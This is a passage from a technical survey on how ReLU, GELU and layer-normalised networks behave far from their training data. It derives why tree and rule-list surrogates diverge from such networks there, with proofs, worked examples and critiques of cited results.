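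$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{r \ne k} e^{(\alpha_r - \alpha_k) + (\beta_r - \beta_k)t}}.$$

If class $k$ has the largest slope, every exponent tends to minus infinity and $p_k$ tends to 1. For example, with two classes whose scores differ by $0.5t - 2$, the probability of the leading class is 0.95 at $t = 10$ and 0.9997 at $t = 20$. A tree leaf that predicts 0.95 does so along the whole ray, so from $t = 10$ onward the two models' probabilities differ by at most 0.05, even though the difference between their underlying scores grows without limit.

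Hein and colleagues prove this limit for almost every direction, provided that no linear region gives two classes the same linear part. They consider this condition very weak for a normally trained network, unless its output is constant. A small network can still violate it. If the two class scores are 0 and $\max(0, x - 4)$, both are 0 when $x$ is below 4, so the probabilities stay at one half. Directions in which the scores stay constant are much less likely in a network with many inputs and many units.

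Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfident classifiers, divides the slopes by the same constant. The probability still approaches 1, but more slowly.

Hein and colleagues measured how far out this happens by multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor until the classifier reached 99.9% confidence. They compared ordinary training with a method that adds noise images to the training data, searches near each one for the version on which the network is most confident, and penalises that confidence. The table gives the median factor over 10,000 trials.

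| Training data | Ordinary training | Training with the noise penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.5 | $3.0 \times 10^{15}$ |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.1 | 49.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 8.1 | 45.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 9.9 | 9.9 |

The penalty usually increased the distance at which the networks became nearly certain, enormously so on MNIST, but they always became nearly certain eventually. Most of the scaled images are invalid because their pixel values exceed the permitted maximum, and the theorem guarantees nothing within the permitted range. But when the scaled images were clipped to that range, the ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them.

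### Where the straight line begins

The architecture allows a ReLU network's last bend to lie any distance beyond the data, as in the subnetworks of a neural additive model. The network $\max(0, x - 4) - 2\max(0, x - 1000)$ agrees with the running example at every $x$ up to 1,000 and then turns downward with slope $-1$. Ruling out such late bends requires considering how the network's weights were learned.

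Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, analyse extrapolation in networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent on the squared error. They use the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, which treats the network as infinitely wide and the training steps as infinitely small. In this limit, the hidden units' weights barely change from their random starting values, and training is equivalent to kernel regression, which predicts from weighted similarities to the training points. Of all the functions that fit the data, the network learns the one with the smallest norm in the kernel's feature space.

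Their first theorem concerns a ray from the origin in direction $v$. It states that there is a constant $\beta_v$ such that, for any step $h > 0$ and any tolerance $\epsilon > 0$,

$$\left| \frac{f\big((t + h)v\big) - f(tv)}{h} - \beta_v \right| < \epsilon$$

at a distance $t$ of order $1/\epsilon$. In other words, the slope approaches its final value at a rate of $1/t$. The ray lemma cannot give this result, because an infinitely wide network can have infinitely many linear regions, and because the lemma includes no rate even for a finite one.

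The rate comes from where random units bend. A unit with one input computes $\max(0, w_1 x + w_2)$ and bends at $x = -w_2/w_1$. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are independent draws from the same normal distribution centered at 0, half of all units bend between $-1$ and 1, about 3.2% bend above 10, and about 0.32% bend above 100. For large $t$, the share that bends above $t$ is close to $1/(\pi t)$, and only those units can change the slope past $t$. With more inputs, the same calculation applies to angles between vectors.

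The constants hidden in the rate depend on the training data and the direction, so the theorem does not establish whether the prediction is nearly straight at, say, twice the training range. Xu and colleagues tested this on ordinary networks with two or four layers and 64 to 512 units per layer. They trained the networks on simple formulas with up to eight inputs, using more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings. For each network, they drew 5,000 random directions, collected about 100 predictions along each one from the edge of the training region outwards, and fitted a straight line to each set of predictions.

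The main text reports that the $R^2$ of these lines is always above 0.99, while the appendix, which describes the procedure, reports this for more than 96% of cases. This $R^2$ measures how straight the predictions are, not how accurate they are. A threshold of 0.99 is also less strict than it sounds, because the predictions extend to about ten times the size of the training region, and a straight line fitted to the parabola $x^2$ over a similar stretch has an $R^2$ of about 0.95. The experiment therefore shows that the predictions are close to linear overall, but it could miss a modest bend just outside the data.

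The origin has a special role in this theory because the units' bends cluster around it. It usually lies among the data, since analysts tend to centre their features, but if one feature is an uncentred calendar year between 2000 and 2020, the origin is far outside the training range. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) studies an extreme version of this case. The network again has one hidden layer and is in the NTK regime. The training points move infinitely far away in one direction, and the network makes predictions near the origin.

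According to Kim's theorem, these predictions follow a quadratic curve, so the first and second derivatives along a direction exist and all higher ones are zero. This is compatible with the linear tail because predictions still become linear along a ray that continues past the origin. A finite network would approximate such a curve with many small bends.

The quadratic result needs an independent check before anyone relies on it, because the main text reports no experiments and one step of the proof may not hold. As the data move farther away, all entries of the kernel matrix approach the same value, and a matrix with identical entries has no inverse. Kim keeps only this leading part, adds a small number $\delta$ to the diagonal, inverts the result and lets $\delta$ shrink to zero. The discarded terms are negligible compared with the leading part but not compared with $\delta$, and the exact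 inverse depends on them.

### What sets the slope

For one input, Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, gives an exact answer under different assumptions. His network has one hidden layer plus a separate linear term. It fits every data point exactly and, among all such networks, has the smallest sum of squared weights in its hidden units. Hanin proves that from the second-to-last data point onwards, the network follows the line through the last two points:

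$$\beta = \frac{y_m - y_{m-1}}{x_m - x_{m-1}}.$$

The same holds at the other end, with the first two points. Earlier work had shown that minimizing the weights minimizes the total change of slope across all bends. A bend beyond the last data point would only add to this total, as it would to the bending penalty behind natural cubic splines, so the network that turns downward at 1,000 cannot have the smallest weights.

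The formula also shows that predictions beyond the data can be very sensitive to noise in the last points. If the last two points lie at 9.9 and 10, and noise raises the response at 10 by 0.1, the slope increases by 1 and the prediction at $x = 20$ by about 10. Networks that fit noisy data less closely should be more stable. Hanin does not study optimisation and leaves open whether gradient descent with a slight penalty on the weights finds a network that the formula describes.

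Now suppose that the data come from $x^2$, densely sampled between $-3$ and 3. The line through the last two points is then nearly the tangent at 3, which is $6x - 9$. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, use the same tangent to estimate the right-hand tail of a ReLU network trained on this function. The resulting error is

$$x^2 - (6x - 9) = (x - 3)^2,$$

which is 9 at $x = 6$ and 100 at $x = 13$. This is the network's error against the true function, which does not enter into a surrogate's fidelity.

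More training data inside the range improves the fit there without changing the form of the tail. Rocha and colleagues trained ReLU networks that could bend at most twelve times on 5 to 150 points from $x^2$. With more points, the error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of bends the networks used only rose from 10 to 12. The extra data mainly helped the networks place their bends better.

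They also compared three activation functions, training networks with one hidden layer of 64 units on $x^2$ between $-3$ and 3. All three networks fitted the training range almost exactly and diverged from the parabola just outside it. The sigmoid network levelled off because each of its units approaches a constant in both directions. Its two plateaus were near 20 and 23, well above 9, the value of $x^2$ at the edge of the data.

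The third activation, GELU, is a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use. It computes $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Like SiLU, it approaches a sloping line on one side and zero on the other, so one might expect a whole GELU network to do the same. Two units with opposite input weights already behave differently:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(x) + \mathrm{GELU}(-x) = x\big(2\Phi(x) - 1\big),$$

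which approaches $|x|$ on both sides.

In a network with one hidden layer, let $w_i$ be the input weight of unit $i$ and $a_i$ its output weight. The slope on the far right is the sum of $a_i w_i$ over the units with positive $w_i$, and the slope on the far left is the sum over those with negative $w_i$. The trained GELU network had 34 units with positive input weights and 30 with negative ones, which gave slopes of $+5.50$ on the right and $-5.93$ on the left. Its outputs at $x = 200$ and $x = -200$ were about 1,100 and 1,180, while the true value at both is 40,000.

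Rocha and colleagues trained 15 GELU networks with 4 to 128 units to test how general this is. Fourteen diverged on both sides. The other had only positive input weights, so its left tail flattened to the output bias while its right tail stayed sloped. It also fit worst among the networks of its width.

Between $-6$ and 6, the GELU network followed the parabola more closely than the other two. The paper attributes this to the GELU network's two opposing linear tails, but a ReLU network also has two such tails, so they do not explain the difference between the two networks.

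The slope formula for ReLU networks extends to GELU networks of any depth. GELU differs from $\max(0, z)$ by at most about 0.17, and this difference divided by $t$ goes to zero as $t$ grows. The asymptotic slope of a GELU network is therefore the output at $v$ of a ReLU network with the same weights and no biases. The same argument works for SiLU. Replacing ReLU with either of these smooth activations changes little for a surrogate far from the data.

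### When the line is correct

A linear tail can only match a target that is nearly linear along rays. Xu and colleagues tested this on several functions. They trained on 20,000 points with every input between $-1$ and 1, or in a similar region, and tested on ranges that were sometimes at least ten times as wide. They mainly measured error as a percentage of the true value.

| Target | Along a ray from the origin | Extrapolation |
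|---|---|---|
| quadratic, $x^\top A x$ | grows as $t^2$ | fails |
| sum of $\cos(2\pi x_i)$ | oscillates | fails |
| sum of $\sqrt{x_i}$ | grows as $\sqrt{t}$ | fails |
| sum of $\lvert x_i \rvert$ | grows as $t$ | succeeds with suitable settings |
| linear, $w \cdot x$ | changes in proportion to $t$ | succeeds with suitable data |

Even when the target is linear, correct extrapolation depends on the training data. The second theorem of Xu and colleagues requires the support of the training distribution to include a connected set with at least one point in every direction from the origin. Under this condition, a network with one hidden layer in the NTK regime converges to the correct linear function everywhere as the number of training points grows.

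A small data set can also be enough. With $d$ inputs, $2d$ points provably suffice if they are $d$ mutually perpendicular vectors and their negatives. In a check on 100 such training sets, the infinitely wide network's computed predictions had zero test error up to rounding.

Ordinary linear regression needs much less, because its coefficients are determined whenever every feature varies and there is no exact linear dependence among the features. A ReLU network's slope can change, so a fit on one side of the origin does not fix its predictions on the other. If the target is $2x$ and all the training inputs are positive, the function $2\max(0, x)$ fits them perfectly and predicts 0 for every negative input. Gradient descent cannot correct this through units that are inactive on all the training rows, since those units receive no gradient.

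In the experiments with linear targets, Xu and colleagues used up to 32 inputs and removed some directions from the training data, either by fixing the first feature at 0.1 or by restricting some features to only positive or only negative values. The extrapolation error then became much larger. Spurious correlations can cause the same problem in real data. If camels appear only in desert photographs, the training data do not cover the direction that combines a camel with another background.

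Rocha and colleagues give two conditions for correct extrapolation, representability and observability. Representability means that the network can express the target exactly, which for a ReLU network requires the target to be continuous and made of finitely many linear pieces. Observability means that the training data determine which expressible function is correct. With a single input variable, they take this to mean that every bend in the target lies inside the training range.

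The function $|x|$ meets both conditions if the data include both sides of zero, and the reported extrapolation error of a ReLU network in this case is essentially zero. A sawtooth with fifty teeth is representable, but training data that cover only three teeth do not determine the other forty-seven. In the running example, data from 0 to 10 include the bend at 4, but data from 5 to 10 contain only the sloping part. A network that extends this slope to the left predicts $-4$ at $x = 0$ instead of 0.

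The two conditions are not quite sufficient, because many networks can agree on the data and still bend elsewhere. For correct extrapolation, training must also tend to produce functions without unnecessary bends, as in the settings that Hanin and Xu and colleagues analyse. Results for other activations show that small errors inside the training range can become large outside it. When Xu and colleagues used the activation $z^2$ to learn a quadratic target, networks with two layers extrapolated well but networks with four did not. A four-layer network with this activation computes polynomials of degree up to eight. A leftover term of $0.001x^8$ would be at most 0.001 between $-1$ and 1, the training range, but would add about 390 at $x = 5$, the edge of the test range.

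With more than one input, the observability condition must also be reworded. The function $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 4)$ bends along the entire line $x_1 + x_2 = 4$, which no bounded training region can contain. It is more workable to require enough data points from every linear piece of the target that extends to infinity. The number of such pieces can grow quickly with the number of features. The sum of $|x_i|$ over eight features has $2^8 = 256$ of them, so 20,000 points spread evenly over a cube centred on the origin provide about 78 per piece. With 20 features there are more than a million pieces, and the same number of points would leave at least 98% of them empty.

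## Networks whose predictions level off

The straight-line tail of a ReLU network depends on every layer growing in proportion to its input far from the data. Layer normalisation, a standard component of transformers and many other networks, breaks this proportionality. It rescales the $n$ values $z_1, \dots, z_n$ of a layer separately for each input:

$$\tilde z_j = \frac{z_j - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} z_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} (z_j - \mu)^2}.$$

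Multiplying all the $z_j$ by the same positive number also multiplies $\sigma$ by that number, so every $\tilde z_j$ stays the same. Far along a ray, the values that enter the normalisation have the form $p_j + t q_j$. As $t$ grows, the constants $p_j$ become negligible, and the normalised values approach those of $q$. The later layers are continuous, so the prediction approaches a constant.

The squares of the $n$ normalised values average to 1 for any input, so no value can exceed $\sqrt{n-1}$ in size. A fixed network therefore has bounded outputs over the whole input space if every path from input to output passes through a layer norm. A skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, can bypass the normalisation and let the outputs keep growing. Many transformers prevent this by normalising again just before the output.

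For example, suppose that a layer computes the four values $x$, $-x$, $c$ and $-c$. Their mean is 0 and their variance is $(x^2 + c^2)/2$, and the next layer can combine the normalised values into

$$h(x) = \frac{c\,x}{\sqrt{x^2 + c^2}},$$

which is close to $x$ when $x$ is small and approaches $c$ when $x$ is large. With $c = 100$, the network $\max(0, h(x) - 4)$ closely resembles the running example $\max(0, x - 4)$ at first. It outputs 5.95 instead of 6 at $x = 10$, and 15.6 instead of 16 at $x = 20$, but it never exceeds 96.

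### A limit that depends on training

In this example, nothing in the architecture fixes the height of the plateau. Raising $c$ to 10,000 improves the fit on the data and moves the plateau to 9,996. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, use a general version of this construction to show that architecture alone gives no common limit. Each network with a layer norm is bounded, but among all the networks that minimise the training loss, some have plateaus as high as one likes. (Their construction matches the original network only approximately, but extra units in the later layers can remove the remaining error on a finite training set.)

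A limit that follows from the training data must therefore take into account how training chooses among these networks. Ziomek and colleagues do this in the NTK regime of infinitely wide networks. The kernel $\Theta(x, x')$ is the inner product of two gradients, those of the network's output at $x$ and at $x'$ with respect to all the weights. With a single training point $(x_1, y_1)$, the trained network's prediction, averaged over random initialisations, is

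$$\mathbb{E} f(x) = y_1\, \frac{\Theta(x, x_1)}{\Theta(x_1, x_1)}.$$

In a fully connected ReLU network without a layer norm, $\Theta(t x_1, x_1)$ eventually grows in proportion to $t$, so the expected prediction grows without limit along the ray through $x_1$ unless $y_1 = 0$. Ziomek and colleagues prove in their first theorem that for any such network, some finite training set makes the expected prediction unbounded. Other training sets keep it bounded. For example, if all the responses are 0, the expected prediction is 0 everywhere.

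If a network has at least one layer norm anywhere, $\Theta(x, x)$ stays below some constant $C$ at every input. The gradients for weights before the normalisation contain the values that feed into those weights, which grow with the size of the input. But these gradients also pass back through the normalisation, which divides them by $\sigma$, and $\sigma$ grows at the same rate, so the ratio approaches a finite limit. The weights after the normalisation receive only normalised values, so their gradients do not grow either.

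A bounded kernel implies bounded predictions. For $N$ training points with responses $y_i$,

$$\left|\mathbb{E} f(x)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{C N}{\lambda_{\min}}}\; \max_i |y_i|,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of kernel values between training points, which the theorem assumes to be positive. This is a standard bound for kernel regression. The formula in the paper differs, with the largest response under the square root, and it cannot be right as printed. Doubling every response doubles the expected prediction but raises that bound by only 41%. The error does not affect the conclusion that the predictions are bounded for any finite training set.

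The bound can be too large to be useful in practice. If two training inputs nearly coincide, $\lambda_{\min}$ is close to zero, so densely sampled data can make the bound enormous. The theorem also describes the average over initialisations, and a single trained network can differ from that average. Extensions in the same paper cover GELU and SiLU activations, and networks with convolutions or attention if they start with a linear layer followed by a layer norm.

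In networks that start this way, the kernel depends on two inputs only through an angle. With one feature and biases of standard size, this is the angle between the vectors $(x, 1)$ and $(x', 1)$. The angle between $(x, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$ is 84.3 degrees at $x = 10$ and 87.1 degrees at $x = 20$. It never reaches 90 degrees, so the vectors for all inputs above 10 lie within 6 degrees of each other.

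The prediction can still change considerably within those few degrees. Suppose such a network matches the running example at the edge of the data, with value 6 and slope 1 at $x = 10$, and its output keeps rising at the same rate per degree. It then reaches about 11 at $x = 20$ and levels off near 16.

Ziomek and colleagues checked the theory on networks of ordinary width, with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units and a single input. They trained on data from a sine curve, a straight line and a parabola, using five random initialisations each. Networks without a layer norm continued the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line. With layer norms, the predictions soon levelled off on all three data sets. It made little difference whether the layer norm came before the first hidden layer, the last, or all of them.

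Levelling off can be a disadvantage. When the data come from a straight line, only the network without a layer norm continues the line correctly. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded prediction can be wrong, although layer norms did improve accuracy in their benchmark on unusually large proteins.

### Drift towards the average prediction

Some networks with many inputs approach a constant for a different reason. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions often drift towards

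$$c^* = \arg\min_{c}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(c, y_i),$$

the best prediction for a model that ignores its input. For squared error, $c^*$ is the average training response. For a classifier, it assigns each class its share of the training labels.

They tested this on eight data sets, using convolutional networks for the seven that contained images and DistilBERT, a small transformer, for the one that contained Amazon reviews. The shifts included replacing photographs with sketches, blurring portraits, and using skin images from patients in another country.

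Kang and colleagues measured how unusual a set of inputs was by training a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training inputs. A score of 0.5 meant the classifier could not distinguish the two sets, and 1 meant it always could. As this score rose, the networks' predictions generally moved closer to $c^*$ under all three loss functions tested.

With one of the losses, the network predicts both an average and a spread, and the predicted spread increased as the inputs became more unusual. This agrees with $c^*$, whose spread has to cover all the training responses. It is inconsistent with the outputs all simply shrinking towards zero.

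The evidence for transformers is much weaker than the evidence for convolutional networks. It comes only from the reviews, and Kang and colleagues kept only misclassified reviews in the shifted set to make the shift larger. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have moved the average prediction towards $c^*$.

Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. When they altered handwritten digits to mislead a classifier, its predictions moved away from $c^*$. The predictions of a network that estimates age from portraits also moved away from $c^*$ when they added impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels. The network predicted higher ages for noisier portraits, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

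### Unusual directions and large distances

Kang and colleagues propose that predictions level off because training aligns a network's weights with the small number of directions in which the internal values of training inputs mostly lie. An unusual input would produce values that overlap less with those directions, so its signal would weaken from layer to layer until the biases largely determined the output. In the image classifiers they measured, the signal in later layers shrank as inputs shifted further from the training data. When they set the signal in a late layer to zero, the remaining biases produced an output close to $c^*$.

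A small example shows how this fits with linear growth. Let $u$ be a direction of length 1 in a space of 1,000 features, and let the network compute

$$f(x) = 2 + 3\max(0, u \cdot x) - 3\max(0, -u \cdot x) = 2 + 3\,u \cdot x.$$

Suppose the training inputs are evenly spread along $u$, with $u \cdot x$ between $-10$ and 10. The predictions on them range from $-28$ to 32 and average 2. A new input of length 10 in a random direction is typically almost perpendicular to $u$, with $u \cdot x$ about 0.3 in magnitude, so the network predicts roughly 2, give or take 1. If that input is made 100 times as long, its prediction typically differs from 2 by about 95.

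The drift towards the average and the linear tail can therefore occur in the same network. Predictions drift towards the average when an input turns away from the directions that mattered in training, and they grow when the input moves far out along almost any fixed direction. With a single feature, every input lies along $u$ or $-u$, so it can't turn away and only the growth occurs.

The theoretical analysis by Kang and colleagues fits this reading. It considers inputs of length at most 1 and mainly ReLU networks without biases, which satisfy $f(tx) = t f(x)$ for every positive $t$. The outputs of these networks grow linearly in magnitude along every ray from the origin on which they are not zero, so the analysis supports expecting small outputs in unusual directions but not at large distances.

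Rocha and colleagues give a broader explanation of why predictions level off in some networks and grow without bound in others. They point out that a softmax keeps probabilities between 0 and 1, that normalisation limits internal values, and that the output for unusual high-dimensional inputs can depend on little more than the biases. They restrict their claim of unbounded growth to regression networks without normalisation.

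The role of high-dimensional inputs has the best support of the three. Kang and colleagues found that the signal weakened similarly in networks with and without normalisation, and they observed the drift in regression networks, which have no softmax. A softmax also does not explain a drift towards the class shares, since a ReLU classifier's probabilities usually approach 0 or 1 far along a ray.

Ziomek and colleagues add that when a ReLU network has very many inputs, its kernel is nearly constant until the input values become quite large. The network's predictions can therefore look almost flat over the region an experiment covers, even if they eventually grow.

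### Surrogates for networks that level off

When a network's predictions level off, the gap between the network and a tree stays bounded, but it need not shrink to zero. The tree keeps predicting the value of its outermost leaf, and the network may level off at a different value. The three-leaf tree from the running example stays at 4.5, while the network with the layer norm and $c = 100$ approaches 96, so the gap approaches 91.5. A tree that copied the sigmoid network trained on $x^2$ would keep predicting a value near 9, well below both of the network's plateaus.

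If the network's output drifts towards its average outside the training data, the tree's prediction can be too high. The running example has an average output of 1.8 over the interval from 0 to 10, so a network that returned to 1.8 for unusual inputs would differ from the tree's 4.5 by 2.7. A rule list whose default covers the far region can be closer to the network. The second rule list for the running example has a default of 1.5, only 0.3 from the average. If few training rows reach the default, an analyst could set it to the network's average output with little loss of fidelity on the training data.

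If an additive surrogate continues linearly with a nonzero slope outside the training data and the network levels off, the gap between their predictions grows without limit. Matching the tails therefore requires knowing whether the network's predictions level off.

Even a modest gap between surrogate and network can change a decision. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for naming each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 or for abstaining. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned $-4$, and abstaining earned 0. Naming a class without looking at the image has an average reward of $-3.5$, so a network whose predictions drift to the average abstains. The networks abstained more often as the researchers added noise to the images. A tree fitted to such a network on clean images sends every noisy image to an existing leaf. If that leaf predicts the highest reward for naming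 a class, the tree gives an answer where the network would abstain.

### Inputs with hard limits

Pixel values, percentages and test scores have a fixed minimum and maximum. If every feature has such limits, the gap between a network's predictions and a tree's is bounded on all valid inputs, as it is inside the training range, even if the network has no layer norm.

The gap depends on how much of the permitted range the training data cover. Suppose that $x$ in the running example is a percentage and the training data reach only 10. At $x = 100$, the ordinary ReLU network outputs 96 and the tree 4.5. This gap of 91.5 is the same as the gap between the tree and the plateau of the network with the layer norm. If the permitted range ended at 12, the gap beyond the data would be at most 3.5.

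With images, small effects can add up over many pixels. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If changing each pixel from black to white raises a network's output by 0.05, and the effects add, changing all of them raises it by about 39. An image can also fall outside the training range even when all its pixel values are valid. The corner pixels are black in every MNIST training image, so an image with a white corner pixel is outside that range.

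Ziomek and colleagues describe a robot arm whose control network might output extreme voltages when it receives camera images brighter than any in its training data. The camera's maximum pixel value limits the voltage, but this limit may be far above a safe level.

Hard limits also do not determine whether a classifier becomes certain or drifts towards the class shares. Hein and colleagues clipped their noise images to the permitted range and still obtained very confident predictions, while many of the shifted images that Kang and colleagues tested led to less confident ones.

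## The proof that surrogate and network diverge, and its conditions

Far enough along a ray, a ReLU network's output changes linearly with distance, while a tree or rule list predicts a constant. The gap between them grows without limit unless the network's slope along the ray is zero. The derivations and worked examples that follow are original, except where a named work is credited.

### The gap along a ray

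Let $f$ be the network, $g$ the tree or rule list, and $x + tv$ a ray. Beyond some distance $T$, both models have reached their final form:

$$f(x + tv) = \alpha + \beta t, \qquad g(x + tv) = c.$$

From there on, the gap between them is

$$|f(x + tv) - g(x + tv)| = |\alpha - c + \beta t|.$$

If $\beta \ne 0$, the gap is at least $|\beta| t - |\alpha - c|$, which exceeds any limit for large enough $t$. If $\beta = 0$, the gap stays at $|\alpha - c|$. Between $0$ and $T$ the gap is bounded, because the network is continuous and the tree predicts only finitely many values. Along a given ray, the gap therefore grows without limit exactly when $\beta \ne 0$.

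The quality of the fit plays no part in this proof. A tree with a million leaves and an $R^2$ of 0.9999 on the data eventually diverges at the same rate as a tree with three leaves. The result does depend on several conditions:

- The surrogate's output must be bounded. This holds for trees, rule lists, forests, boosted trees, EBMs and soft trees.
- The network's output must keep growing linearly. Layer normalisation on every path prevents this. So do radial basis function units, which respond only near stored points: Hein and colleagues prove that a classifier built from them gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data.
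- The asymptotic slope $\beta$ must be nonzero in the direction of travel.
- Inputs must be able to move far in that direction, which a percentage or a pixel value cannot.
- The comparison must use numerical outputs, since labels and probabilities behave differently.

A plain ReLU network can eventually become flat in every direction. The network $\max(0, x) - \max(0, x - 1)$ is 0 up to $x = 0$, rises to 1 at $x = 1$, and then stays at 1. A tree with $n$ equal-width leaves between 0 and 1 is never more than $1/(2n)$ away from it, even at $x = 1{,}000{,}000$.

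### Computing the slope in one forward pass

The scaling argument given earlier proves that the slope $\beta$ equals $f_0(v)$, the output at $v$ of the same network with every bias set to zero. A stronger result bounds the difference between the original and zero-bias networks at every input, which makes it possible to guarantee a gap between the surrogate and the original network at a finite distance.

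Feed the same input $z$ to both networks and let $\delta_\ell$ be the size of the difference between their values after layer $\ell$. At the input there is no difference, so $\delta_0 = 0$. Multiplying by the weight matrix $W_\ell$ enlarges the difference by at most a factor $\|W_\ell\|$, the bias $b_\ell$ adds at most $\|b_\ell\|$, and applying $\max(0, \cdot)$ cannot enlarge it. Hence

$$\delta_\ell \le \|W_\ell\|\, \delta_{\ell - 1} + \|b_\ell\|.$$

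This bound depends on the weights and biases but not on $z$, so after the last layer a single constant $C$ satisfies $|f(z) - f_0(z)| \le C$ for every input. Hertrich, Basu and colleagues (2021) use the same induction in *Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks*, a paper on how many layers a network needs to compute the maximum of several numbers.

Without biases, the output grows in exact proportion to the input, so $f_0(tv) = \beta t$. Setting $z = tv$ gives

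$$|f(tv) - \beta t| \le C.$$

If no prediction of the surrogate is larger than $M$ in size, the same bound gives

$$|f(tv) - g(tv)| \ge |\beta|\, t - C - M$$

for every $t > 0$. The gap must therefore exceed any chosen size $D$ once $t$ is larger than $(D + C + M)/|\beta|$. For a deep network, $C$ can be very large, because it involves products of the norms of many weight matrices. The gap may then reach $D$ long before this distance.

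The bound applies to the average slope between the origin and $tv$, which determines the size of the gap. It doesn't show that the network is already straight at $tv$. The theorem of Xu and colleagues concerns the local slope at $tv$, but only for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer.

Ebrahim, Hussein and El-Kotory (2026), in *Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?*, prove the bias-free formula for rays from any starting point and for networks with max pooling and parallel branches. They apply it to a trained network with 18,273 parameters, which takes a 6-by-6 map of a medical risk model's errors and outputs a score. They wanted to know which patterns of error would make the score grow without limit as more patients entered the data.

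For five such patterns, they compared the bias-free output with the slope of the full network. The two agreed to within $3.5 \times 10^{-6}$ when the slope was measured between $t = 2{,}000$ and $t = 4{,}000$. When it was measured between $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $t = 2{,}000{,}000$, they agreed to within $1.3 \times 10^{-15}$, close to the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic.

Some biases are easy to overlook when computing $f_0(v)$:

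- Many analysts standardise features by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The subtraction acts as a bias, so the direction $v$ needs only the division. Ebrahim and colleagues treat the scaling of their maps in this way.
- Batch normalisation rescales a layer's values with averages stored during training. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, note that it keeps a classifier's scores bounded on the training data but not necessarily elsewhere. In a trained network it only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds fixed numbers, and the added numbers count as biases.

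Ziomek and colleagues show that leaky ReLUs scale exactly in proportion to their input, so the formula applies to them unchanged. With GELU or SiLU, one must replace each activation with a ReLU before the forward pass. Otherwise, a single GELU unit with weight 1 and no bias gives 0.84 at $v = 1$ instead of its asymptotic slope, 1.

The bias-free network cannot replace the original network on the data. *A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations* (2019) proves that if a continuous function does not scale in proportion to its input, every ReLU network without biases approximates it with at least some fixed positive error, regardless of the network's size.

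### A worked example

Take the network

$$f(x) = 2\max(0, x) - \max(0, x - 1)$$

with training inputs spread evenly from 0 to 3. It equals $2x$ up to $x = 1$ and $x + 1$ from there on. With the only nonzero bias removed, it becomes $f_0(v) = 2\max(0, v) - \max(0, v) = \max(0, v)$. The asymptotic slope is therefore 1 to the right and 0 to the left.

The surrogate is a tree with four leaves of width 0.75, each predicting the network's average over its interval. These averages are 0.75, 2.083, 2.875 and 3.625. On the training range, the mean squared error is 0.0894 and the variance of the network's output is 1.222, so

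$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{0.0894}{1.222} \approx 0.93.$$

Beyond 3, the tree keeps predicting 3.625.

| $x$ | Network | Tree | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.625 | 0.375 |
| 6 | 7 | 3.625 | 3.375 |
| 30 | 31 | 3.625 | 27.375 |

To the right, the gap grows by exactly 1 per unit. To the left, it stays at 0.75 because the slope is zero. The finite-distance bound also holds. If we measure each layer's difference by its largest entry, the weights and biases give $C = 3$, so the gap at $x = 30$ must be at least $30 - 3 - 3.625 = 23.375$.

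For inputs spread evenly from 3 to 6, the network's average output is 5.5 and its variance is 0.75. When a surrogate predicts a single constant, its mean squared error is the network's variance plus the squared difference between the network's average and that constant. The fidelity is then

$$R^2 = -\frac{(5.5 - 3.625)^2}{0.75} \approx -4.7.$$

A constant therefore cannot have a positive $R^2$ on inputs where the network's output varies, even inside the training range. If all new inputs fall between 0 and 0.75, the tree uses only its first leaf and its $R^2$ is exactly 0, although it differs from the network by at most 0.75. So an $R^2$ of zero or below does not by itself show that a surrogate is diverging.

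$R^2$ also does not measure how far a surrogate has diverged. Suppose that the gap is $d$ at the edge of the data and grows from there at rate $|\beta|$. For inputs spread evenly over a stretch of length $L$ beyond the edge,

$$R^2 = -3\left(1 + \frac{2d}{|\beta| L}\right)^2.$$

In the example, $R^2$ is about $-37$ between 3 and 3.3, where the gap is at most 0.675, and about $-3.02$ between 3 and 303, where the gap reaches 300.375. $R^2$ improves as the gap widens because the variance of the network's outputs also grows. Reporting the gap in output units alongside $R^2$ therefore gives a better measure of fidelity outside the training data.

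### Fitting on a wider range

An analyst can query the network at any input and so can fit the tree on a wider range than the training data cover, but this only moves the point beyond which the tree's output is constant.

Suppose the analyst fits the tree on inputs from 0 to 30 and keeps the leaves 0.75 wide, which takes 40 leaves instead of four. The fit between 0 and 3 does not change, and the gap at $x = 30$ falls from 27.375 to 0.375. At $x = 300$, the gap is still 270.375, compared with 297.375 for the original tree. The extra leaves reduce the gap by 27 at every point beyond 30, but it still grows by 1 for each unit increase in $x$.

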